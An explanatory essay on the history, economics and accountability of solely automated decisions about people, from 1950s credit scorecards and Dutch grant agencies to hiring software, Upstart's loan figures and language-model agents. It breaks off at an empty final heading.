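# Algorithms that decide alone: why consequential decisions were automated and who answers for them

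## What it means for an algorithm to decide alone

Automated decision-making is the use of software to reach decisions about people. Lenders use it to grant or refuse credit, public agencies to work out benefits, and employers to sift applications and set pay. Often the software only advises, and an official or manager decides. A decision is solely automated when it takes effect on a person without meaningful human involvement, as when nobody looks at the case first. People disagree about whether such decisions are better than human ones, and about who should answer for the bad ones. The answers to both questions depend on what the software does and what people still do.

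An algorithm here is roughly a computer program that turns information about a person into an output. Saying that it "decides" is shorthand. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that every AI system that makes decisions does so because an organisation decided to use it for that task. This organisation, the deployer, often buys the algorithm from another firm, the vendor, whose staff have already made many of the important choices.

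### One loan application

A woman applies for a credit card on a bank's website, entering her income, her employer and how long she has lived at her address. The bank's software fetches her credit report from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of who owes what and who pays on time. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes what happens next. It is a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, gives its examiners. The text dates from March 2007, so the method is not new.

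Errors can come from the data. Lenders report to credit bureaus voluntarily, and some have left out their customers' credit limits. The scoring software may then substitute a customer's highest past balance for the missing limit. Suppose an applicant owes $900 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so she is using 18% of her credit. If the limit is missing and her highest balance was $1,000, the software calculates 90% instead, and her score falls.

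The score is usually a sum. A traditional scorecard gives points for each answer, such as a long spell at one address or a clean payment record, and the software adds them up. The FICO score, the best known in the United States, runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months. To build a scorecard, analysts take a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants the bank refused. They then look for the answers that distinguish good accounts from bad ones.

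People choose the algorithm's goal when they first define what counts as "bad". Banks tend to count an ordinary borrower as bad if a payment is 90 days late or the bank has written off the debt, but the definition differs from bank to bank. In other fields the choice is more open. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks what an employer should mean by a "good" employee. If it means someone who is rarely late, the algorithm will mark down people who live far from work, who may well be poorer, however good they are at the job.

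People choose the training data too. The refused applicants in the bank's sample never had an account, so nobody knows how they would have paid. The bank would lose too much money if it lent to people it expects to default just to improve the model, so analysts fill the gap with assumptions, a step they call reject inference. When the data are earlier human decisions, the algorithm copies their faults. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that in the 1980s used its past admission files to build a program for sorting applicants. The selectors had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias.

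A score has no effect until management sets a threshold, the score at which refusal becomes approval. Let *p* be the chance that an account goes bad, *G* the profit on a good account and *L* the loss on a bad one. Lending pays when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With invented figures of $300 for *G* and $2,700 for *L*, the bank breaks even at a 10% chance of default. The threshold also depends on the bank's goals. The FDIC notes that management can lower it to grow the business and accept more losses. An applicant whose file hasn't changed might therefore get a card one year and a refusal the next.

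The threshold also depends on the accuracy of the probability behind each score. In an example from the manual, a bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank is seeing five in 20. With the invented figures above, that difference turns an expected profit of $150 per account into an expected loss of $450. The software will keep approving those applicants until somebody checks the chart against the bank's results.

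The software then opens the account if her score clears the threshold and refuses her if it does not. This is now routine in parts of consumer lending. According to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, 91% of the loans that the US lending platform Upstart arranged in the third quarter of 2025 needed no human intervention "by Upstart". That wording leaves open what its partner banks do. The figure is also the company's own, and it counts only loans made, so it does not show how many people the software turned away.

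Management also decides on the exceptions. Some banks have staff review applications that score close to the threshold. Staff may also override the score, approving someone below the threshold or refusing someone above it. The FDIC tells its examiners to expect few overrides when the scoring works, because a bank that overrides a great many scores effectively has no threshold and can no longer tell whether its scoring works.

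Notice and appeal come last. In the United Kingdom, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. (The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions as data protection regulator on 30 September 2026, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).) For the applicant with the missing credit limit, the appeal may be her first chance to tell anyone about the mistake. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare this with dealing with a loan officer, to whom she could have pointed out the mistake.

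### From advice to sole decision

People choose an algorithm's goal, training data, threshold and exceptions, but they do so for applicants in general, before any particular person applies. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the part of the ICO's draft guidance that interprets UK data protection law, does not count these choices as human involvement in an individual decision, because a designer cannot alter a particular outcome. It does not count a later appeal either. In one of its examples, a bank's algorithm decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and staff look at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The regulator treats this decision as lacking meaningful human involvement.

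Decisions range from decision support, in which a person uses an algorithm's output as advice and then decides, to solely automated decisions, which nobody reviews. Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrates decision support with a bank employee who reads an AI system's assessment of a customer before deciding on a loan. The ICO's example is a manager who reviews clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness. A decision is solely automated when, for example, an algorithm resets a factory worker's pay rate for each shift and nobody checks it. Nominal review, or rubber-stamping, falls between the two, because a person signs off without examining the case.

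Nominal review causes most of the trouble because it looks like decision support on an organisation chart. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports from earlier research that reviewers often lack the time, context or skills to do more than nominal review, and some follow the computer to limit their own responsibility. Under the ICO's criteria, a person is meaningfully involved only if they assess the case, weigh the relevant data, understand the system and its limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. It is hard to tell from outside whether someone meets these criteria, because a reviewer who never departs from the output may be rubber-stamping it or carefully checking a system that is usually right.

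An organisation may label a tool decision support without noticing that the tool is really making the decisions. The ICO spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, published in *Recruitment rewired* (2026), was that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most of them had thought their tools were decision support, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers came forward voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't be used to estimate a rate for employers in general. Still, many of these employers seem to have misdescribed their hiring even though they were willing to discuss it with the regulator.

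EPIC, an American privacy group, sees a loophole in any rule that covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, because a deployer can add a person at the end of the process who relies only on the machine's conclusion. Under the ICO's criteria, that person's role would not count as meaningful involvement, so the rule would still apply. The objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of enforcement than of the rule's wording, since someone has to find out what the reviewer actually did.

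The scale applies to cases more than to systems. If a bank refers borderline scores to its staff, those applicants get a human decision and everyone else gets an automated one from the same software. The same is true of spot checks, which the ICO says are not enough because the unchecked cases remain solely automated. The ICO's position is in some tension with the FDIC's. The FDIC worries about bad loans and wants few overrides, while the ICO wants reviewers to be free to change any outcome that is called a human decision. A bank can satisfy both by acknowledging that most of its decisions are automated and having staff properly review the few it refers to them.

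### Online and offline, advising and deciding

Algorithms differ in what they affect and in whether a person makes the decision. Some affect what a person sees on a screen, while others affect her money, work or home. Both kinds include algorithms that decide alone and algorithms that leave the decision to a person. In a common account, algorithms began online, ranking search results and posts, then moved offline to decide about loans and jobs. That account conflates the two differences.

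| | A person decides, with advice | The algorithm decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on what someone sees online | Software flags a post and a moderator removes it | A feed orders posts; a filter removes spam |
| Effect on someone's life offline | A bank employee reads a score and decides on a loan | Software refuses a credit application or freezes an account |

A news feed already decides alone. No editor approves the order of posts for each user, and with millions of users none could. The ICO describes a video service's recommendations, based on a customer's viewing history, as solely automated but typically without significant effect. Each such choice has low stakes, and the user can undo it by scrolling on. An applicant whom software has refused a flat cannot do that. The algorithm makes the final decision in both the feed and the bank's refusal, but the refusal has higher stakes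 and is harder to reverse.

A consequential decision is one that substantially affects a person's access to money, work, housing, health care, education, public benefits or liberty. It can take place entirely online, as with a loan application. The boundary is not sharp. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that many small decisions can add up, as when automated pricing makes one group of customers consistently pay more. The ICO adds that a decision that is trivial for most people may matter a great deal to a few, and gives the example of an online game that profiles children to keep them playing.

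### Rules, scores and language models

An algorithm can decide alone without machine learning, the technique by which software derives its own rules from examples. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation. An organisation can write existing rules into software, as agencies do for benefit eligibility. It can train software to imitate past human judgements, as in the automated grading of essays. Or it can use software to find which facts in the data predict an outcome, such as repayment, and base decisions on the prediction. How a rule was made doesn't determine who applies it. A clerk could add up a scorecard's points by hand, and benefit software can turn people away without using machine learning.

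A system that applies fixed rules can also decide alone, unless the rules are so simple that whoever wrote them could foresee every case. The ICO excludes very simple rules, such as a shop's rule to accept some payment cards and not others, because the shop has decided in advance and its system merely applies the rule. Benefit rules are rarely so simple. Programmers make mistakes in translating them, or settle vague passages themselves, and so end up making policy. The finished form also can't record circumstances that nobody anticipated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a home care assessment that asked about foot problems, in which the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

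Australian lawmakers have defined automated decisions broadly. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they have arranged for a "computer program" to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. The duty may cover ordinary software and decisions that a person ultimately makes, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

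Language models can read ordinary text, so they let software act on material that a scorecard can't use, such as a covering letter or a doctor's note. A model can take in both and return "approve" or "refuse". If the deployer connects that answer directly to the action, the model decides alone in the same sense as the scorecard. Businesses already use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to look up customers and update their records (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Those tasks are clerical, but an agent with authority to turn down an insurance claim would be making consequential decisions.

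### Who has to answer

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that automation can make a decision seem to come from no one. Some philosophers go further and argue that it can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. Accountability is a different and more practical idea. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

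Several practices called accountability fail this test. A bank that publishes its scoring method is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the method. Scholars dispute whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely giving information.

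The definition applies to algorithms fairly easily, because the actor can be an organisation and need not be the one who handled the case. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bovens's scheme to public agencies and places responsibility with the people and bodies that build, buy and use the systems. She writes mainly about algorithms that advise officials, which she considers the usual arrangement in government. The ICO takes a similar view of AI agents. Heaton quotes its director of technology regulation as saying that the agents' autonomy does not excuse poor compliance.

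For the refused loan applicant, accountability comes down to four things:

- Explanation: the bank tells her, or a body acting for her, why it refused her and on what data.
- Liability: the law makes a particular party, whether the bank, the vendor or the credit bureau, answerable for the harm.
- Sanction: that party suffers for what it did, through a fine, a dismissal or public censure.
- Redress: somebody corrects the decision or compensates her.

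When software wrongly refuses a woman a credit card, punishing the bank, correcting the decision and explaining it can happen separately. A regulator may fine the bank without reversing the refusal, and an ombudsman with no power to punish anyone may still get her the card. She may also receive a full and accurate account of how the software miscounted her credit limit, and find that no one has a duty to correct the error.

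## How automated decisions spread from websites to loans, benefits and jobs

When the web became public in the early 1990s, American lenders had been scoring applicants for more than thirty years, and a Dutch agency had been letting a computer decide on student grants since 1986. The common account that algorithms began online and then moved offline therefore doesn't fit these cases well. It fits hiring better, and it fits work that people get through an app best. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, applied this account to employment in a report from about 2018, arguing that firms brought data-mining techniques from the consumer world into the workplace.

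### Credit scoring from the 1950s

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American stores and in finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). By the end of the 1970s, most of the country's largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used it. They built their models from their own customers' records, sometimes with consultants' help.

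Scoring changed which applicants got credit as well as how fast they got it. Loan officers often worked through a series of hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could reject an application at the first one it failed. A scorecard adds up all the factors, so a strength can make up for a weakness. An applicant with heavy debts but a spotless payment record might therefore pass a scorecard even if an officer would have rejected them for their debts. Officers also differed from one another because each relied on personal experience of who repaid.

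The figures from the 1970s are good evidence that scoring was normal by then, but weaker evidence that nobody read the applications. The Federal Reserve Board uses the term "credit-scoring system" only for lending in which a statistical model makes the decision mechanically, but it adds that many loan officers who decide for themselves also look at a score.

As late as the 1960s, even the largest credit bureaus covered only a few cities. A national system took shape in the late 1970s and 1980s, and in 1987 the first widely available general-purpose scores went on sale. These scores used only the bureaus' records, so a lender could buy a score for someone it had never dealt with. Lenders used them to select people for credit offers, so they were targeting advertising at individuals using an algorithm's predictions before the web existed.

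### Mortgages in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, American mortgage lenders still did most of their underwriting, the work of checking whether a borrower qualifies, by hand. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes how that changed. In 1993 the lender Countrywide rolled out a system whose rules came from watching expert underwriters work. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, piloted their own systems from 1994 and released them from 1995. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first mostly automated the company's existing manual, while Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector used new rules derived from statistics on past loans. Within about two years the industry had examples of all three kinds of automation that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish: written rules, imitation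 of human judgement, and prediction.

For most ordinary applications, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". A caution sent the file to an underwriter, who could still approve it. Some lenders ran every application through one of the two systems and had staff examine only those it didn't accept, so borrowers the software rated as safe could qualify without human review.

Many lenders signed up for Loan Prospector quickly but used it little at first. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reported that 700 lenders were using it within two years of its release and it was scoring more than 1,000 mortgages a week. That averages only one or two a week per lender. By 2023 lenders were using the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac systems to underwrite about two-thirds of new American mortgages.

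Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separated the effect of new rules from the effect of faster processing by comparing early users of Loan Prospector with early users of Desktop Underwriter in the same ZIP codes, before and after adoption. Both groups had automated, but only Loan Prospector users had new rules. A lender's choice of system seems to have depended on which company it already sold loans to, not on its borrowers or local market, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than most evidence in this history. Loan Prospector raised lending at high multiples of income by about 10%. Where early users had a market share one standard deviation higher, house prices rose by an extra 1.8% over three years. Automation cut the average time from application to closing by only about four days, so the new rules mattered more than the time saved.

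Economists disagree about whether new mortgage underwriting technology affected prices. In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (2019), Foote, Loewenstein and Willen concluded that it had no material effect. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this conclusion assumes lenders adopted the systems at once, and that they in fact adopted them gradually. The low weekly volumes in American Banker's report support that point. It is not disputed that the shift took place in the 1990s, when, Foote and colleagues also find, lenders largely replaced human assessments of credit risk with model predictions. Online mortgage lending came later. Lenders with a fully online application process still had only 2% of the market in 2010, according to *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* by Fuster, Plosser and colleagues.

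### Dutch agencies that removed the caseworker

The clearest early record of software deciding alone comes from two Dutch government agencies, one for student grants and one for traffic fines. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows both over several decades.

Officials at the grants department used to judge each student's talent and need themselves. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. But their decisions could be arbitrary. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department turned down students he had seen arriving by car.

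The department brought in machines in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Automating each step forced it to standardise the one before. A computer can print a standard letter only if officials sort their decisions into fixed categories, and fixed categories require a fixed method of assessment, which requires the same facts about every student. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail. From then on staff typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person looked at the application only if the student objected.

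The Dutch police and courts made the same change to speeding fines almost in one step. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each take account of the circumstances. That year the government moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, with fixed penalties. Cameras photographed the number plates, police staff entered the data, and a central collection agency's computers generated and sent the fines without human intervention. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might have got the fine reduced, but the new law didn't allow this.

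Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a move from "street-level" bureaucracy, where officials deal with citizens and use their own judgement, through "screen-level" to "system-level" bureaucracy, where staff design and maintain the systems and handle no individual cases. They call the grants office of 1986 screen-level because its staff still typed in forms. But under the definition of a solely automated decision used here, the computer was already deciding alone, since the staff entered the forms without deciding on them. The officials who pressed the button in the early 1980s gave only nominal review.

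Legislators made both changes possible by removing discretion from the law, which left officials little to do. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion then moved to the people who write the software, because someone has to decide what vague terms mean. The grants agency's designers, for example, interpreted a term about travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected.

Zouridis and Bovens's argument covers what they call "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing could be automated in the same way. In a later chapter (2020), they describe large agencies that also use data science to direct their resources and interventions. In the two Dutch agencies, then, software decided cases alone without machine learning.

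### From the web to hiring and platform work

Search engines and social networks made automated decisions familiar to the public. Silva and Kenney (2018), in *Algorithms, Platforms, and Ethnic Bias*, list Google's advertising auctions and Facebook's article recommendations alongside credit ratings, mortgage approvals and the ranking of job candidates. They note that most algorithmic decisions at that time still used regression, a long-established statistical technique used in many credit scorecards. They also describe decisions moving online, the reverse of the usual account in which automated decisions spread from websites to areas such as lending and hiring.

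The story may be popular because of when people began to worry. Silva and Kenney date the rise in public concern to a 2014 White House report on privacy that also covered digital discrimination. That same year, Rieke, Robinson and Yu warned in *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* that computers were making more and more of the key decisions about jobs, health care and housing. By then most people had used search engines and news feeds for years, but few had heard of the systems used to decide loans or fines, so the offline uses looked newer.

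Hiring did adopt methods and data from the web. The Century Foundation describes software firms that build a profile of each applicant from thousands of details, including address, social media use and choice of web browser. They add information from data brokers and score the result against the employer's ideal. One of these firms, Cornerstone OnDemand, found that people who had installed a browser such as Chrome or Firefox stayed in their jobs 15% longer than people who used their computer's default browser. A score that used this finding would count against someone applying from a library computer. Another firm, HireVue, advertised that it collected 20,000 data points from an applicant's video interview, including intonation.

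Still, the web added to an existing practice. Employers had been searching résumés for keywords and setting personality quizzes for years, as the Century Foundation acknowledges in its report, and the British medical school described above was using a computer program to sort applicants in the 1980s. The foundation is also campaigning against these products, and much of its evidence comes from vendors' marketing. That marketing shows what employers could buy, but it is weaker evidence of how many let the software reject applicants.

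Platform work best fits the common account that automated decisions spread from websites to other areas. Companies such as Uber took the online marketplace, in which software matches buyers with sellers and collects ratings of both, and used it to assign driving jobs. They had no dispatchers to replace, because software assigned the trips from the start. Drivers can lose their jobs over low ratings, which on a shopping site only move a seller down the page.

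### What each technology made possible

Digital records let organisations learn from past cases. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen describe how mortgage lenders in the 1990s assembled large sets of loan-by-loan records and used them to estimate who would default. Earlier computers had too little memory for such detailed records, so credit bureaus dropped the vaguer entries in their files, such as how responsible a borrower seemed, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*. This made the files easier to compute with but removed some of what a loan officer would have known.

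Data brokers supply information about strangers. Credit bureaus were doing this by the late nineteenth century, when lenders and shops wanted to be warned about customers who hid their debts. By 2007 the three national bureaus held records on about 225 million Americans and sold over a billion reports a year to lenders, employers and insurers. An employer could therefore judge an applicant using data a lender had collected.

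Software had begun to decide on benefits and loans before applications moved online. The web's main contribution was probably to make applicants enter their own details, using the software's categories, which removed the last clerks from the process. The Dutch grants agency, for example, needed staff to type in paper forms until about 1996, when students began to send their details by floppy disk, modem and the internet.

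Cheap prediction made it worthwhile to assess very small transactions. A scoring system costs a lot to build, but the Federal Reserve Board points out that applying it to a few million cases costs little more than applying it to a few hundred. The Board thinks lenders could not, without scoring, have offered large numbers of small loans at the rates they charged, though this is an expert judgement rather than a measured effect.

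Software sold as a service lets an organisation automate decisions without building its own system. In 1987 a lender could already get a score from a bureau at once. Lenders who used Loan Prospector relied on rules that Freddie Mac kept secret from them. Today Upstart charges banks a fee to collect applications, assess the risk, verify the borrower and deliver the offer, according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to investors. When many organisations rent the same system, a change by the vendor affects them all. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together in counties whose lenders shared an underwriting system.

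### Language models and agents

These earlier systems all needed someone to enter a person's circumstances as checkboxes and numbers first, but a language model can process an applicant's letter directly. The deployer gives the model written criteria and the applicant's documents, then asks for one of a fixed set of answers, such as "grant", "refuse" or "ask for more evidence". An AI agent can also take steps such as requesting a missing payslip, checking it against another record and closing the case.

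Bovens and Zouridis expected software to suit law with an if/then structure and to struggle with law that lists interests for an official to weigh. In one of their examples, an official has discretion to decide whether a student's parents count as "unwilling to pay". A programmer in 1986 had to replace that question with a rule or leave it to a person. A language model can read the family's letters and return an answer. Software alone can therefore make more kinds of decision than before, although an answer in the right format may still be a bad one.

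Using a language model also changes who exercises discretion. The designers of the Dutch grants system decided what each term meant, and a court could examine their choices. With a language model, the meaning depends partly on the deployer's instructions and partly on training by a company that may never have heard of the benefit in question. The model can give reasons for its answer, but they may not describe how it reached that answer, whereas a scorecard's points can be read and added up.

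It is harder to establish what organisations had actually handed over by 2026. The agents that Heaton described this year were doing clerical work. Upstart reports using its own AI models to assess risk, verify income and identity, and detect fraud. It had automated 92% of its loans in the second quarter of 2025 and 91% a year later, so its high level of automation did not depend on the latest language models or rise as they improved. Language models are more likely to change areas where the evidence is written in prose, such as job applications, medical claims and appeals.

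### Why organisations wanted it

Both of the best-documented histories involve heavy caseloads. The Dutch grants scheme widened and brought in more applicants. When interest rates fell, American borrowers rushed to refinance, and mortgage lenders had to find underwriters quickly. Countrywide's main aim was to handle more loans per employee. The timing is consistent with heavy caseloads leading to automation, but neither history includes a comparison with busy organisations that didn't automate. Bovens and Zouridis say that size is not enough without managers who want efficiency and a coalition of lawyers and system designers to carry the change through. The Dutch case doesn't support the idea that budget cuts caused automation, since the grants scheme was growing as it automated.

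Some statistical evidence suggests that borrowers want quick answers. Fuster and colleagues found that online mortgage lenders processed applications about 20% faster than other lenders, after adjusting for differences in loans, borrowers and places, and that their loans did not default more often. The online lenders' market share rose from 2% to 8% between 2010 and 2016. This growth is consistent with borrowers valuing speed, but these lenders also differed from banks in other ways, so it can't be attributed to speed alone.

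Distrust of human discretion is easy to document as a motive, and the case of the grants official and the sewing helps explain why people wanted rules. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from refusing credit on grounds such as race, sex or marital status. A vice president at FICO, which sells credit scores, told Marketplace that scoring let lenders decide consistently. The law cannot explain why scoring began, because stores had started using it some fifteen years earlier. But it may have sped up adoption in the late 1970s by giving lenders a new reason to be able to show how they decided.

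Politicians' campaigns against benefit fraud plausibly encouraged automation, but there is little evidence that they caused it. An agency that suspects fraud has a reason to check everybody, which only software can do cheaply. In the best-known example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters. Automated checks and harsh fraud policy operated together in that case, but it doesn't show that the policy caused officials to stop taking part in decisions. Private lenders have a more practical reason to care about fraud, because a lender that couldn't keep it low while automating would have to bring staff back. Upstart reports that it increased its level of automation while keeping fraud very low.

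There is better evidence for procurement as an explanation. Lenders that wanted to sell certain loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to meet those companies' secret automated rules, and could do so only by using the companies' systems, so the buyer of the loan in effect chose the algorithm. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's comparison depends on this, since existing sales relationships determined which system a lender used. Procurement explains the choice between systems better than it explains the decision to automate at all. Public bodies also buy software from outside. For example, an independent contractor supplied one Dutch city's benefits software.

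### What carried over from the web

Companies hoped to use social media data in lending decisions. In 2015 Facebook patented a way for a lender to reject an applicant if the average credit rating of the applicant's online contacts was too low. FICO announced the same year that it would begin to assess social media activity. Its chief executive suggested that how often people wrote "wasted" in their profiles helped to predict repayment. The patent and the announcement are evidence of what the companies intended, but they don't show that any lender refused anyone on this basis.

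Methods spread in both directions between web companies and lenders. Web companies predicted clicks with logistic regression, which credit scorers were using to predict default. At least one executive also moved from the web to lending. Dave Girouard ran Google's business-software division before co-founding the lending company Upstart in 2012, though one example doesn't show that such moves were common.

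The habit of testing carried over more clearly. Web companies routinely show two versions of a page to different users and keep the one that does better. Upstart does something similar with loans, keeping some on its own books to test its models on new products. These test loans made up 51% of the loans it held in June 2026.

Lenders don't get feedback as quickly as websites do. A search engine can record within seconds whether a user clicked. A credit score typically predicts what a borrower will do over the next 18 to 24 months, and even that may be too soon to judge a loan. In mid-2026 Upstart was still forecasting that personal loans it had arranged in 2023 and early 2024 would earn less than their target. A lender can therefore make many more loans with a faulty model before it knows how the earlier ones turned out.

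Errors in grants and fines do more harm and take longer to undo than errors in a news feed. A student wrongly refused a grant had to lodge a formal objection before anyone would review the decision. Web companies notice when users leave, but people fined for speeding cannot choose another agency. The Dutch collection agency at first left its telephone number off penalty notices because it did not want the public to contact it. At the grants agency, complaints piled up for years, and managers reorganised it only around 1996, a decade after it automated its decisions.

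### How common sole automation is

Nobody can read a rate of sole automation from the available figures, because each source counts something different.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied one Dutch city's algorithm register, which listed 18 systems in use and two that the city had retired. One of the 18, called Avola, applies the written rules for welfare eligibility. The city describes it as decision support because caseworkers make the final decision. A list of systems doesn't show how many people each one affects or how often caseworkers depart from its answer. Auditors and researchers have also complained that such registers disclose too little or are too technical for citizens to follow.

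Company filings count transactions, and Upstart reported that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were made with no human involvement "required by the Company". For personal loans this covers everything up to payment, but for car and home loans only the steps up to approval. The 91% is an average across loan types, and Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) put the figure for home loans at just over a quarter. Fewer than 20% of the people who asked Upstart for a rate that quarter ended up with a loan. Some of the others turned down an offer and some didn't get one, and the filing does not give the share of refusals that software made alone.

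Employer surveys often measure what companies intend to do. The Century Foundation cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 71% of companies called data analysis a priority for recruiting and managing staff, while only 8% said they had usable data. The ICO's more recent conversations with employers revealed more about what the tools do, but included only employers who volunteered.

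| Source | What it counts | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Troya and colleagues | Systems on one Dutch city's register | 18 in use | Number of decisions; how often staff disagree |
| Upstart, second quarter of 2026 | Loans made without its staff | 91% | Refusals; work by partner banks |
| Upstart, first quarter of 2026 | Home loans made without its staff | Just over 25% | The same |
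| Johnson and Tzur-Ilan | New US mortgages underwritten with two systems, 2023 | About two-thirds | Whether a person also examined the file |
| ICO, 2025–26 | Over 30 employers that volunteered | "Many" likely relied on sole automation | Any rate for employers in general |

Official labels probably understate automation. Organisations usually choose their own labels, and they have a reason to choose "decision support" where the law puts extra duties on solely automated decisions. Others mislabel their tools in good faith, as many of the employers who spoke to the ICO seem to have done. If the Dutch grants department had filled in a register in 1983, it could truthfully have written that an official approved every application, even though the official just pressed a button. Companies that report to investors have the opposite incentive, because a high rate of automation suggests low costs.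 A company could therefore describe the same system as automated in its accounts and as decision support in a public register.

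## Economic models of when the human is removed

In the simplest economic account, an organisation keeps a human reviewer as long as the errors she prevents would cost it more than her time. Economists have added that a reviewer may work less hard when her decision isn't final, and that she may misread the algorithm's advice. They also note that many of the errors she prevents would hurt the applicant far more than the organisation, so the cheapest arrangement for the organisation can be a bad one overall.

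### Prediction and judgment

Under the threshold rule, a lender who would gain $300 on a good loan and lose $2,700 on a bad one refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of defaulting, because above that point the expected loss exceeds the expected profit. Once the lender has determined those two amounts and has a prediction of the applicant's chance of default, a program can apply the rule as well as a person can.

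*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) starts from a more general version of this rule. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays *S*, and a risky action, which pays *R* if things go well and *r* if they go badly. For a lender, refusing is safe and pays nothing, while lending pays $300 or loses $2,700. The model assumes good and bad outcomes are equally likely, so a lender with no prediction refuses everybody. If software reveals the true outcome with probability *e*, the expected payoff rises to (*e*/2)*R* + (1 − *e*/2)*S*. Software that reveals the truth 80% of the time would earn this lender an average of $120 per applicant, all from loans the lender would otherwise have refused.

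In this model, judgment means working out what an outcome is worth when nobody could write that down in advance. A case may have a hidden advantage or cost that a person has some chance of noticing. When predictions are poor, the lender usually refuses, so only noticing a hidden advantage can change the decision. When predictions are good, the lender approves the promising cases, and only noticing a hidden cost can change those approvals. Better prediction therefore makes staff who find reasons to approve less valuable and staff who find reasons to refuse more valuable.

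That result assumes that refusal is the safe choice. This is reasonable for a lender, which loses little by turning away a stranger, but less so for a benefits agency, because a claimant who is refused can lose her home.

Agrawal and colleagues also show how limited attention might lead people to leave decisions to software even when they would make those decisions better themselves. Suppose an officer is responsible for 100 business loans and 100 personal loans that software has approved, and one in ten of each has a hidden problem. Spotting a problem saves $1,000 on a business loan and $200 on a personal loan. If she reads only the business files, she spots half of their problems and saves $5,000. If she reads all 200 files, she has less time for each, spots only 35% of the problems and saves $4,200. She saves more by leaving the personal loans to the software, even though she would have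 caught three or four bad ones.

In the general model, the officer monitors the cases where judgment is worth most and leaves those below a cut-off to the software. She would still improve on the software at the cut-off, so an organisation can have good reason to automate a decision even if the software is worse at it than its staff. The model also implies that if high-value cases become more common, she concentrates on them and leaves more of the rest to the software, so more complicated work can lead to more automation.

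In their model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment is accurate, although they acknowledge the evidence of bias. They also assume that no machine can exercise judgment, at least for now. They expect this to change as staff interventions become training data, but they see limits. Rare events provide too few examples, privacy rules keep some facts out of the data, and staff who expect the software to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that machines will increasingly take over judgment and that the lasting constraint will be checking their work. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how often officials hand over decisions that they would have improved.

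### Who has the last word

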